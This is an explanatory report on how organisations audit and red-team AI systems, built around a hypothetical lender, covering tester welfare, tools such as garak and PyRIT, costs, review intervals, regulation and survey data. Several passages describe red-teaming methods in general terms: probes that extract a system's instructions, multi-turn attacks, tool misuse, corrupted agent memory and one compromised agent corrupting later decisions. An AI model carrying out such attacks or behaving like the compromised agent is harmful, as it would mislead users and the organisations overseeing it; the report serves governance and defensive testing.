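Some red-teamers spend their days getting a system to produce threats, racist abuse or sexual violence. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this differs from content moderation, in which people mainly review material that others have made. A red-teamer has to think like someone who wants the material, write the request, revise it until it works, document the result and start again. Someone testing for racist output may have to adopt a white supremacist's perspective and coded language.

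Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

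This evidence doesn't show how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm, and the participants in one Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. But Pendse and colleagues make a good case for treating the risk as an ordinary workplace hazard that the employer has to reduce. Many of the people affected have little support, because they are contractors without health benefits or because confidentiality rules limit who they can talk to.

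Most tests of a lender's assistant are mild, but some are distressing, such as posing for hours as a customer whose debts have led to thoughts of suicide. The lender could explain the material beforehand, let testers refuse without penalty, rotate the worst tasks and pay for counselling, including for contractors. Software can do some of the reading, but one of Ren and colleagues' participants noted that people first have to label harmful material to train it.

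### Tools for auditors

Auditors use software mainly to find and compare records. Four kinds cover most of the work:

- A model inventory can be a spreadsheet at a small lender, if somebody keeps it up to date.
- A monitoring dashboard calculates drift and error rates, sends alarms and keeps a history of them.
- A fairness library, such as Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, is a set of ready-made calculations for comparing groups. It can measure a gap in approval rates but not explain it.
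- An evidence log stores decisions and changes along with the model version. Auditors should check that the people whose work it records can't edit it.

The most detailed survey of audit tools found many for standards and performance analysis, but far fewer for discovering harms or communicating results. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools up to September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners. About 190 tools helped auditors set or manage standards, about 120 analysed performance, about 45 helped discover harms, and only two helped communicate the results. Most of the tools for standards were documents, such as principles and checklists, and only 8% of them included any code or data.

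The practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. Some found the available frameworks too vague, while others thought they focused too much on fairness. One described a "culture or communications gap" between compliance staff and engineers, which new software is unlikely to close. Some of the complaints matter less to the lender, because many interviewees worked outside the organisations they audited and struggled to get data that an internal auditor can request.

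Later work suggests that the gap has persisted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) concludes that tools, skills and methods haven't kept pace with the complexity of models, although it relies partly on research from 2022 and 2024. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It warns that fitting a standard to auditors' existing habits can make the standard less effective, and recommends specifying who must do what and the minimum activities required. The lender could simply answer yes to a checklist question about whether it monitors its credit model, but having to give the dates of the last alarm and the first response would have exposed the 11-week delay.

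### Tools for red-teamers

Red-teamers have several free tools under active development. Garak, a command-line scanner now at version 0.18.0, is probably the simplest to start with. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes how it works. A "generator" connects garak to the system, a "probe" sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and a "detector" checks each reply for that failure. Garak has more than 190 probes, including some for extracting a system's written instructions.

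By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. That is too few to catch most rare failures, so the lender should increase the number for its most serious risks.

PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team built for its own work, is better suited to long conversations in which each message depends on the last reply. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists version 1.2.1, which has a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and components for building custom attacks. PyRIT can operate a website through a browser, so the lender could test the assistant with its filters and tools in place. Microsoft (2025) also offers a packaged service based on PyRIT, which it released as a public preview.

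The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (15 June 2026) tested how well PyRIT handles threats to agents, such as tool misuse and corrupted memory. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0, which has a new architecture, to 24 July, so the current version may no longer have the gaps that the evaluation found.

Inspect is a general framework for testing language models, and it suits tests that the lender wants to repeat and score the same way each time. It offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations and lets one model grade another's answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* page. The institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, is still labelled "beta".

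The lender would have to add its own tests to any of these tools, because general-purpose probes don't include the lender's rules on late payments or its records of which customer owns which account.

### What automation does well and what it misses

Automation's clearest advantage is scale. One person spending three minutes on each conversation would need about 200 working days to read the 29,956 required to rule out a failure rate of 0.01%. Software can also supply material for attacks. One of Ren and colleagues' testers used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many versions, and the whole team adopted the method.

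Park and colleagues asked 71 people to attack a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks.

The help also made people less careful. Testers often accepted the AI's judgements and draft reports with little change, and its suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. A tester who trusts the AI may overlook the same kinds of harm it does. The four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the tests had covered and whether they could reproduce each attack. They also thought somebody would have to maintain and test the AI agents themselves.

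Software is also poor at judging advice whose harm depends on the customer's situation, so the lender should have people check a sample of the software's grades and examine anything serious.

### Whether organisations have the people and money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, carried out with the consulting firm McKinsey, that asked business leaders about the main obstacles to responsible AI measures. Gaps in knowledge and training were the most common, cited by 59% in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Limited budgets or resources came second at 48%, up from 45%. Reports of knowledge gaps may have risen partly because more organisations attempted the work and discovered what they didn't know.

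Planned spending on responsible AI rises with company size:

| Annual revenue | Under $1 million | $1 million to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 40% | 40% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 22% | 37% |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | 12% | 32% |
| $30 billion or more | 3% | 15% |

Among the largest companies, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million. These sums cover specialist staff, technical systems and legal services, so the share spent on audits and red-teaming is unknown. The lowest revenue band is also so broad that it groups lenders with revenue of $20 million with lenders approaching $1 billion, which probably have little in common.

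In the Pulse survey, 18% of internal audit leaders reported staff cuts in 2025, up from 11% in 2024, and 19% reported budget cuts, also up from 11%. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* notes that the share cutting staff was close to the 19% recorded in 2009, during the financial crisis. The share of leaders who considered their funding insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. In financial services, 32% of audit teams gained staff and 10% lost staff, so a lender may have more capacity than a hospital or a manufacturer.

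Internal audit teams need AI skills as well as enough staff. In *Focus on the Future*, Chambers (2026) reports that only 28% of the internal audit leaders surveyed were confident in their team's ability to audit AI risks effectively. The 213 respondents volunteered from the customer panel of the survey's sponsor, Optro (formerly AuditBoard), so they aren't a random sample. Optro sells AI-powered audit software and benefits if auditors feel unprepared. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. A more concrete problem is that 63% of the organisations had not defined how much AI risk they would accept or a framework for governing AI, which leaves their auditors with few criteria to apply.

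### The cost of one exercise

None of these surveys gives the price of a single model audit or red-team exercise, or the staff-days it takes, so the lender cannot get a reliable budget figure from them. An average would be of limited use anyway, because a single exercise could cover one chatbot or a bank's entire lending system.

The lender can estimate staff time by adding up the tasks. Tracing 60 applications at half an hour each takes four days of 7.5 hours. Reading 300 conversations at three minutes each takes two days, and eight interviews at half a day each, including notes, take four days. Calculations might take five days, and planning and the report another five, so a modest audit of both systems would take 20 staff-days. For a red-team exercise, the lender might allow three days for planning, five days for each of two testers, three for checking grades and writing the report, and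 two for retesting, a total of 18 staff-days. These timings are assumptions, and the lender should replace them with its own records after the first exercise.

The estimate leaves out the time engineers spend answering questions and fixing faults. The testing software may be free, but the vendor may charge for every request to its model. Rebuilding the payment tool could easily cost more than the exercise that found the fault, so the lender should set aside money for repairs before testing starts.

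## What "regular" means in rules and standards

A lender that says it checks its AI regularly might audit it every January, red-team it whenever the vendor replaces the model, or run software every night to measure drift. These checks catch different faults, and many laws and standards let the organisation choose among them.

### By the calendar, on a trigger or all the time

A calendar check happens on a set date whether or not anyone thinks the model needs it. A yearly audit would find the collections team using the credit scores even though nobody had reported a new use. But staff can tidy up beforehand, and a fault that begins just after one audit can continue until the next.

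A triggered check follows an event, such as a new version, a new use, a new tool or an incident. It focuses effort on systems that have changed, but only if somebody notices the event and agrees that it calls for a check. The lender won't check a new language model if the vendor never mentions it. Small edits to the assistant's instructions may each seem too minor to require a test, so the lender could run one after every tenth edit, whatever its size.

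Continuous checks, such as drift alarms, take little effort to repeat once somebody has set them up, but they cover only what that person chose to measure.

Audits are best scheduled at fixed intervals. Auditors judge how controls worked over a period, so they need months of records. A product manager will also find it hard to postpone a date the board has approved. An incident or a new use of the model should still prompt an earlier audit.

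Red-teaming is better triggered by changes to the system than done on a fixed schedule, because its results apply to one version of the system with one set of tools. The best time to attack the payment tool is just before customers get it, and repeating the exercise three months later on an unchanged assistant would probably find much less. But attackers' methods improve even when the assistant stays the same, so a yearly exercise is a sensible minimum. Nightly reruns of old attacks don't replace it, even if a company calls them "continuous red-teaming".

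### What an interval costs

If a fault starts at a random time, it runs for half the interval between checks on average, plus the time it takes to report it:

Affected decisions = decisions per week × (interval ÷ 2 + reporting time)

Suppose the lender makes 2,000 loan decisions a week and its auditors take four weeks to report.

| Time between checks | Average time a fault runs | Decisions affected |
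|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 weeks | 60,000 |
| 3 months | 10.5 weeks | 21,000 |
| 1 month | 6.2 weeks | about 12,300 |
| 1 week | 4.5 weeks | 9,000 |

These are averages. A fault that begins the day after a yearly check would affect about 112,000 decisions.

More frequent checks bring diminishing gains, because a lender makes 8,000 decisions during the four weeks of reporting no matter how often it is audited. A lender could keep quarterly checks and still cut the total from 21,000 to 15,000 by reporting in one week instead of four.

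The calculation assumes that the fault affects every decision, that the next check always finds it and that the lender fixes it the day the report arrives. If the fault affects only 5% of decisions, the yearly and quarterly figures fall to 3,000 and 1,050. If instead it still affects every decision but each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, the figures rise to 164,000 and 47,000. Even these higher figures are optimistic, because they assume each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, while auditors who never look at joint accounts will miss a fault in them however often they audit.

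Quarterly calibration checks on new loans will also reveal little in the first year if borrowers typically take 12 months to default.

Monitoring can matter more than how often audits happen. Suppose it catches 80% of faults and the lender fixes those within two weeks, while the other 20% wait for an audit. With yearly audits, the average number of affected decisions falls to 15,200, which is lower than with quarterly audits and no monitoring. But if nobody reads the alarms for 11 weeks, as in the earlier example, the average rises to 29,600.

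At the earlier estimate of 20 staff-days per audit, moving from yearly to quarterly audits takes 60 more staff-days a year and spares 39,000 decisions from each fault. That is 650 decisions per extra staff-day if such a fault occurs once a year, but only 65 if it occurs once every ten years. At the lower rate, the lender would probably do better to spend the time on its monitoring.

### How US bank supervisors dropped the yearly review

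For 15 years, US banks had a yearly minimum for model reviews. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under the guidance, banks were to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", as quoted in ContrarianAI's *Regulation*, a software vendor's page about banking rules.

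The yearly review was less than a full validation. It was meant to check whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, so a bank could decide that a model needed no new tests that year. Some small banks seem to have thought they had to validate every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (October 2025) told community banks that they could choose how often to validate and that the guidance did not require yearly validation.

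On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for everyone. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by Patomak, a consultancy that advises banks, lists the yearly review among the deletions. Orrick says the yearly review of a bank's model policies was also removed. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of its data and other practical constraints. How often the bank monitors it depends partly on how material the model is.

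Other changes reduce the number of systems to which any schedule applies:

- According to Orrick, the size above which the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant has risen from $1 billion in assets to $30 billion.
- The definition of a model no longer includes simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A program that refuses anyone with three missed payments would probably fall outside it.
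- The exclusion of generative AI extends to agentic AI, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing.
- The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

Even a bank that the guidance covers can depart from it without criticism from supervisors, unless poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

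### The case for the change and the case against

The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to Orrick, the old guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation and documentation, and both the industry and the OCC thought people were applying it more rigidly than the agencies had intended.

Reviewing every model once a year can be wasteful. A hypothetical bank has 300 models, 30 of which approve loans or set its capital, and each review takes five staff-days. Reviewing all of them every year takes 1,500 staff-days, including 1,350 for the less important models. If the bank moved 450 of those 1,350 days to the 30 important models, it could review them quarterly without adding staff-days.

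The weakness in this argument is that the bank can cut the days instead of moving them elsewhere. Patomak, a consultancy, suggests that firms may want to keep yearly reviews for their most material models, particularly those that rely on market assumptions, but a bank can ignore this advice.

Critics have concentrated on generative and agentic AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that rigidly applying the old guidance to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. It recalls that the 2011 guidance followed a financial crisis in which banks had trusted models that underestimated how far losses would move together. It also notes that agents work in networks, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and cites a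 Galileo AI finding that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. If failures can spread that fast, a yearly review would not have stopped them, so their speed is a better argument for continuous monitoring and limits on what agents may do than for bringing back yearly reviews.

Politicians have also objected. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that excluded agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

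The practical effect depends on what examiners do. The American Banker article predicts that they will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI, on grounds of safety and soundness. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2011 document was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance. Banks treated it as close to binding for years, and some may keep reviewing their models every year out of habit.

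Neither the agencies' documents nor the American Banker article gives figures for how many faults the yearly reviews caught. The case for the change is strongest for minor models, on which a yearly review probably found little. It is weaker for a credit model that nobody has altered. A bank that schedules validation around changes to the model could go years without validating it while the bank's applicants change, unless monitoring raises an alarm and somebody acts on it.

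### What US supervisors have done since April

In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

By June, supervisors had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the regulators' efforts to contain AI risks.

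The most detailed document is the framework for "super intelligence" that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners on 4 November. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses this term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so it includes even an ordinary customer-service assistant. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring and internal audit.

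The OCC's framework contains no yearly minimum. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may monitor a system in real time for both average performance and rare but harmful events. How often testing happens, and how independent it is, may depend on how material the use is. The OCC thus favours checks that are triggered by events or run continuously over scheduled ones, but requires none of them. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves.

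The framework could still help a bank decide what to check most often. The OCC suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure, their power to act and how much human oversight they have, since a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. On that basis, the lender's assistant became a higher priority for checks as soon as it gained the payment tool.

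More guidance may follow on products that banks buy. In November, the agencies extended the comment period on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### British banks

The Bank of England's 2023 model-risk principles also set no fixed interval. They call for periodic revalidation of models and for internal audit to assess the whole framework periodically, but they do not require red-teaming. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, so a small lender would usually fall outside them.

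The principles apply to any technology, including AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from the Bank's deputy governor to a committee of MPs, Breeden (2026) rejects the committee's charge that the Bank has taken a "wait and see" approach. Breeden writes that the Bank intends to build on the principles in 2026 and has discussed independent validation and ongoing monitoring of AI with banks' chief risk officers. The letter gives no interval for either.

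### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but an organisation that adopts it must hold internal audits "at planned intervals". The organisation chooses the interval, taking into account the importance of the processes and the results of earlier audits. It must also repeat its risk assessment when significant changes occur, but such changes don't require a new internal audit. A lender could replace the model behind its AI assistant the day after an audit, reassess the risks and leave the next audit until the following year. The standard doesn't require adversarial testing, although a lender could include it among its own controls.

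Certification adds a fixed schedule of outside audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. These visits push an organisation to keep its internal audits up to date, but the outside auditors examine the management system and may look at only a sample of the models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a European lender that built its own credit model would have a provider's duties. It would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, test it before putting it into service and monitor it afterwards. It would also need a written quality management system that specifies its testing procedures and how often it will carry them out, but the Act lets the lender choose the frequency.

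For most high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before launch. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The Act doesn't require a yearly internal audit or explicitly require red-teaming, but a high-risk system must be able to resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses, which would be hard to demonstrate without attacking it. A deployer that bought the system would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The lender's assistant would usually not be high-risk, so these requirements wouldn't apply to it.

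As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the lender should confirm the date in force before drawing up a schedule. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. An old credit model could therefore stay outside the rules for years, even though old models have had the most time to drift.

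### US state and city laws

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was unusually specific about timing. It required deployers of high-risk systems to review them for discrimination every year. They also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The law didn't require red-teaming, but a company that found its own violation through red-teaming and corrected it could use that as part of a defence. The legislature later postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so a lender there would need to check the current text.

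The 2024 text also exempted banks if their supervisors' guidance met certain conditions, including that it required them to audit their high-risk AI regularly for discrimination. The text didn't define "regularly". The federal guidance of April 2026 requires no audits, so a bank would have struggled to use it to claim the exemption.

The AI law Texas passed in 2025 doesn't require private companies to carry out audits or red-teaming, but it offers a legal defence to those that discover a violation through their own testing. California's privacy regulator requires businesses to review their risk assessments of certain automated decisions at least every three years, and to update them within 45 days of a material change. Much of a lender's customer data falls outside those rules because federal financial privacy law already covers it. New York City sets the clearest schedule, requiring a yearly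 bias audit by an independent auditor, but only for automated tools used in hiring and promotion.

| Rule or standard | Audit | Adversarial testing | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Not required | Not required | Depends on the model |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Not required | Not required | Suggests assessment before deployment and after material changes |
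| UK bank principles, 2023 | Internal audit expected | Not required | Periodically |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal audit required | Not required | Planned intervals, plus yearly outside audits if certified |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No internal audit required by name | Not required by name, but systems must resist attack | The provider sets the testing schedule |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Review for discrimination, which the deployer could do itself | Optional, as part of a defence | Yearly |
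| Texas | Not required | Optional, as part of a defence | No interval |
| New York City, hiring and promotion tools | Independent bias audit required | Not required | Yearly |

None of these rules requires deployers to red-team their AI on a fixed schedule. The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

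## How many organisations say they do it

Most rules let organisations decide how often to audit or red-team their AI, so the obvious way to learn what they do is to survey them. Regulators, researchers and security companies have done so, and the reported rates for similar-sounding practices range from 6% to 82%.

Much of that spread comes from differences in the survey questions. Suppose the lender red-teamed its assistant in March and hasn't planned another exercise, while a second lender has a policy requiring a test every year but has never run one. A survey about past tests would count the first lender and a survey about policies would count the second, though neither tests its AI regularly.

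### Red-teaming: 16% or 29%

Some of the most useful recent figures on red-teaming are in IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). IANS, which sells research and advice to security teams, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computer security. They reported that:

- 66% of their organisations had a stand-alone AI policy.
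- 60% kept a register of approved AI tools, and 23% periodically audited or recertified their AI inventory.
- 16% used AI-specific red-teaming and adversarial testing.
- About 71% had not yet tested their AI systems adversarially, and 37% said that doing so wasn't currently a priority.

Of the 113 organisations, 71% said they had never tested, so up to 29% (about 33) had, but only 16% (about 18) used red-teaming. The other 15 or so may have tested once and stopped, as the lender did, or had a general security test that happened to include a chatbot. Some may not have tested at all, because security chiefs who weren't sure would also fall outside the 71%. The 29% is therefore an upper limit on the share that said they had ever tested, and the 16% is closer to the share for which red-teaming is an established practice.

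With only 113 respondents, chance alone could move these figures a long way. The usual 95% margin of error for the 16% is:

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 113) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points

The true figure could therefore be from about 9% to 23%, and for the 29% the range is about 21% to 37%. These ranges assume that IANS drew its respondents at random from all security chiefs, but in practice people choose whether to answer. If 40% of the organisations that red-team replied to such a survey, but only 20% of the others did, a true rate of 9% would show up as about 16%. Security chiefs with nothing to report may well be less willing to answer, though some might reply because they are worried.

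The IANS results also don't show how often anyone red-teams. The regular checks they cover are of other kinds: 23% periodically recheck their inventory of AI tools, and 29% regularly review logs from staff devices or web traffic for patterns of AI use. These checks could reveal an unapproved chatbot, but they wouldn't reveal that a credit model had started to underestimate defaults.

### What larger companies told a seller of security tests

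Pentera (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 52% of surveyed companies including AI-related scenarios in their adversarial testing. In December 2025, the research firm Global Surveyz surveyed senior executives at 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Pentera, which commissioned the survey, sells software that attacks its customers' own systems to find weaknesses.

A chart on the next page shows that only 4% of respondents had not yet added any AI-related scenario, which implies that 96% had. The two figures probably come from different questions. In one, respondents said where their company directs its penetration testers, with "AI ecosystem" among the possible answers. In the other, they said which AI-related threats their company tests for, and the options included phishing emails written by AI and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A company could test whether its staff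 fall for an AI-written email without attacking any AI system of its own, so the 96% is a poor guide to how many companies red-team their models.

Even the 52% probably includes a lot of ordinary security testing. Testers assigned to a company's AI may spend their time on the servers and passwords around a model and never try to manipulate its replies. Three-quarters of the companies said they protected their AI with existing tools not designed for it, and only 11% had dedicated ones. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes a separate survey of more than 300 security professionals, who also relied most often on general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often on AI-specific products.

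The gap between Pentera's 52% and the 29% from IANS is too large to be chance. Part of it comes from Pentera's broader question, and part may come from company size, since Pentera surveyed only large companies. Insurance may also contribute, because 44% of the executives said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration tests on their AI. That requirement gives companies a reason to test, though perhaps only as much as the insurer will accept.

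Pentera misstates the insurance result in a caption that says 44% of insurers require such proof. The survey's respondents were insurers' customers, so a single large insurer that covered 40% of the companies could account for most of the 44%.

Pentera's commercial interest could bias its results in either direction, because it benefits if security chiefs think their competitors already test AI and also if the chiefs feel unprepared. It is safest to treat the 52% as a high estimate of the share of large American companies that have included AI in some kind of security test.

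### Small samples behind striking figures

SandboxAQ, another company that sells security products, commissioned a survey of 102 senior security leaders in the United States and the European Union. According to Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn't*, 28% of their organisations had done a full security assessment focused on AI. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. An assessment could include red-teaming or consist only of interviews and a checklist.

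The 28% is again a share of all the organisations, but only 79% of them were running AI in production. If all those that had done an assessment were in that group, the rate among organisations with live AI would be 28 ÷ 79, or about 35%.

One article describes another of SandboxAQ's results in three different ways. In the opening sentence, 6% of organisations have a comprehensive security strategy designed for AI. Later, 6% have "AI-native" protections across their ordinary computer systems and their AI. A SandboxAQ manager then describes the 6% as those that have put in place any AI security controls. An organisation that filters its chatbot's replies has a control but may have no comprehensive strategy, so the three descriptions can't all fit the same survey answer. The sample was 102, so 6% is about six people.

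The lowest red-teaming figure comes from Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software and surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* reports that 6% of education organisations in the survey had red-teamed their AI. The 6% is a share of organisations, although the article's headline describes it as a share of "student-facing systems". A university that had tested one of its 20 AI systems would count towards the 6%, so the share of systems tested could be much smaller.

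The survey probably had very few respondents from education. An even split of the 225 people across ten industries would put about 22 in each. The article gives four other results for education: 84%, 79%, 74% and 68%. These match 16, 15, 14 and 13 people out of 19, and no other group smaller than 38 fits all four. The 6% figure could be a single yes from 18 people, in which case the 95% range runs from below 1% to about 27%. The survey therefore can't establish that schools red-team their AI less than companies do, though few schools may do it.

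*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had not run AI incident response exercises, in which staff rehearse what they would do after something has gone wrong. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology. Its figure matches the 71% from IANS by coincidence, and neither survey is evidence for the other's result.

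### Hospitals that check their predictive models

The best data on checking deployed AI models comes from American hospitals. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, US government researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, which 2,253 hospitals answered in 2024. The researchers have nothing to sell, and they publish the wording of the questions. Predictive AI here means models that estimate something about a patient, such as the risk of readmission.

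In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic patient records. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

| Check | Any models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

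Only about 3% of hospitals seem to have said they checked no models after launch, since 79% checked some and 18% didn't know. If every hospital that didn't know was checking most of its models after launch, the share doing so would rise from 58% to 76%. It seems more likely that many of these hospitals had no organised checks, since the person answering was usually the chief information officer or someone else who knew the hospital's technology well.

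The share of hospitals that evaluated any models for bias rose from 73% in 2023 to 74% in 2024, while the share that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57%. Apparently, few hospitals started checking for bias, but hospitals that already checked some models extended the checks to more of them.

About 14% of independent hospitals used predictive AI and checked all or most of their models after launch, compared with about 53% of hospitals that belong to a larger group. Among independent hospitals, 37% used predictive AI, and 38% of those users did these checks. Among hospitals in groups, the rates were 86% and 62%. Part of this gap may exist because hospitals could count evaluations that used data from the whole health system. If a group of 20 hospitals evaluates a model once at head office, all 20 can answer yes, even if the model works badly for one hospital's patients.

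These figures don't measure internal audits. The survey treats evaluation and monitoring after launch as one activity, so a single check a month after launch counts the same as a dashboard that somebody reads every day. Its question about who is accountable for evaluating models lists committees, department leaders, senior executives and IT staff as answers, but not internal auditors. No question covers whether the people who checked a model were independent of those who built or chose it.

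Another weakness is that only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond. This can correct for a shortage of rural hospitals, for example, but not for well-organised rural hospitals replying more often than disorganised ones. If the rate among hospitals that didn't respond was 30% instead of 58%, the national figure would be about 44%.

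The journal article *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost identical rates for 2024: 70.7% for accuracy, 56.9% for bias and 58.1% for checks after launch. It uses data from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 58.1% refers to hospitals that evaluated and monitored all or most of their models after launch, but the article doesn't repeat this qualification when it states the figure. About half of the other 42% checked at least a few models, though a reader could easily conclude that they checked none.

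*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. The 2024 rates shouldn't be applied to these newer tools, because a hospital may have good procedures for testing a model that predicts readmissions but none for checking whether the notes are accurate.

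The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire asks about evaluation separately for predictive models and generative AI, so the next results should show how often hospitals evaluate each. It also asks whether hospitals use AI agents, but has no separate question about evaluating them. It doesn't ask about adversarial testing, so even a high rate of evaluation in the 2026 survey wouldn't show that hospitals red-team their AI.

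### Financial firms and other businesses

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of the lender's own sector, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the 118 firms that replied used AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the figure was 86% in the regulators' next survey, published in October 2026.

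In the 2024 survey, the regulators gave firms a list of 16 ways to govern AI. Of the firms using AI, 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework and 82% had a framework, principles or guidelines. When asked how they monitor whether models work, 88% reported using accuracy or similar measures and 72% reported using measures of robustness and stability. These rates are high, as one would expect in an industry that has validated models for decades, but they don't measure whether an independent person checks the results.

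Firms might also present themselves well when a regulator asks, though the published results are anonymous. They were fairly frank about how well they understood AI. Of the firms using or planning to use it, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, largely because so many came from other companies. A firm can calculate the error rate of a model it doesn't understand, but will find it harder to work out why the rate has changed.

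The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey covers organisations across industries, but it gives more information about policies than about testing. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Organisations' average rating of their own responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means they are still integrating responsible AI practices and 3 means all the necessary practices are in place.

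That average, which is based on the organisations' own scores, is a poor guide to how many have reached level 3. If each organisation is at a whole level, an average of 2.3 could mean 85% at level 2 and 15% at level 4, or 35% at level 1 and 65% at level 3. The share at level 3 or above, with all the necessary practices in place, could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

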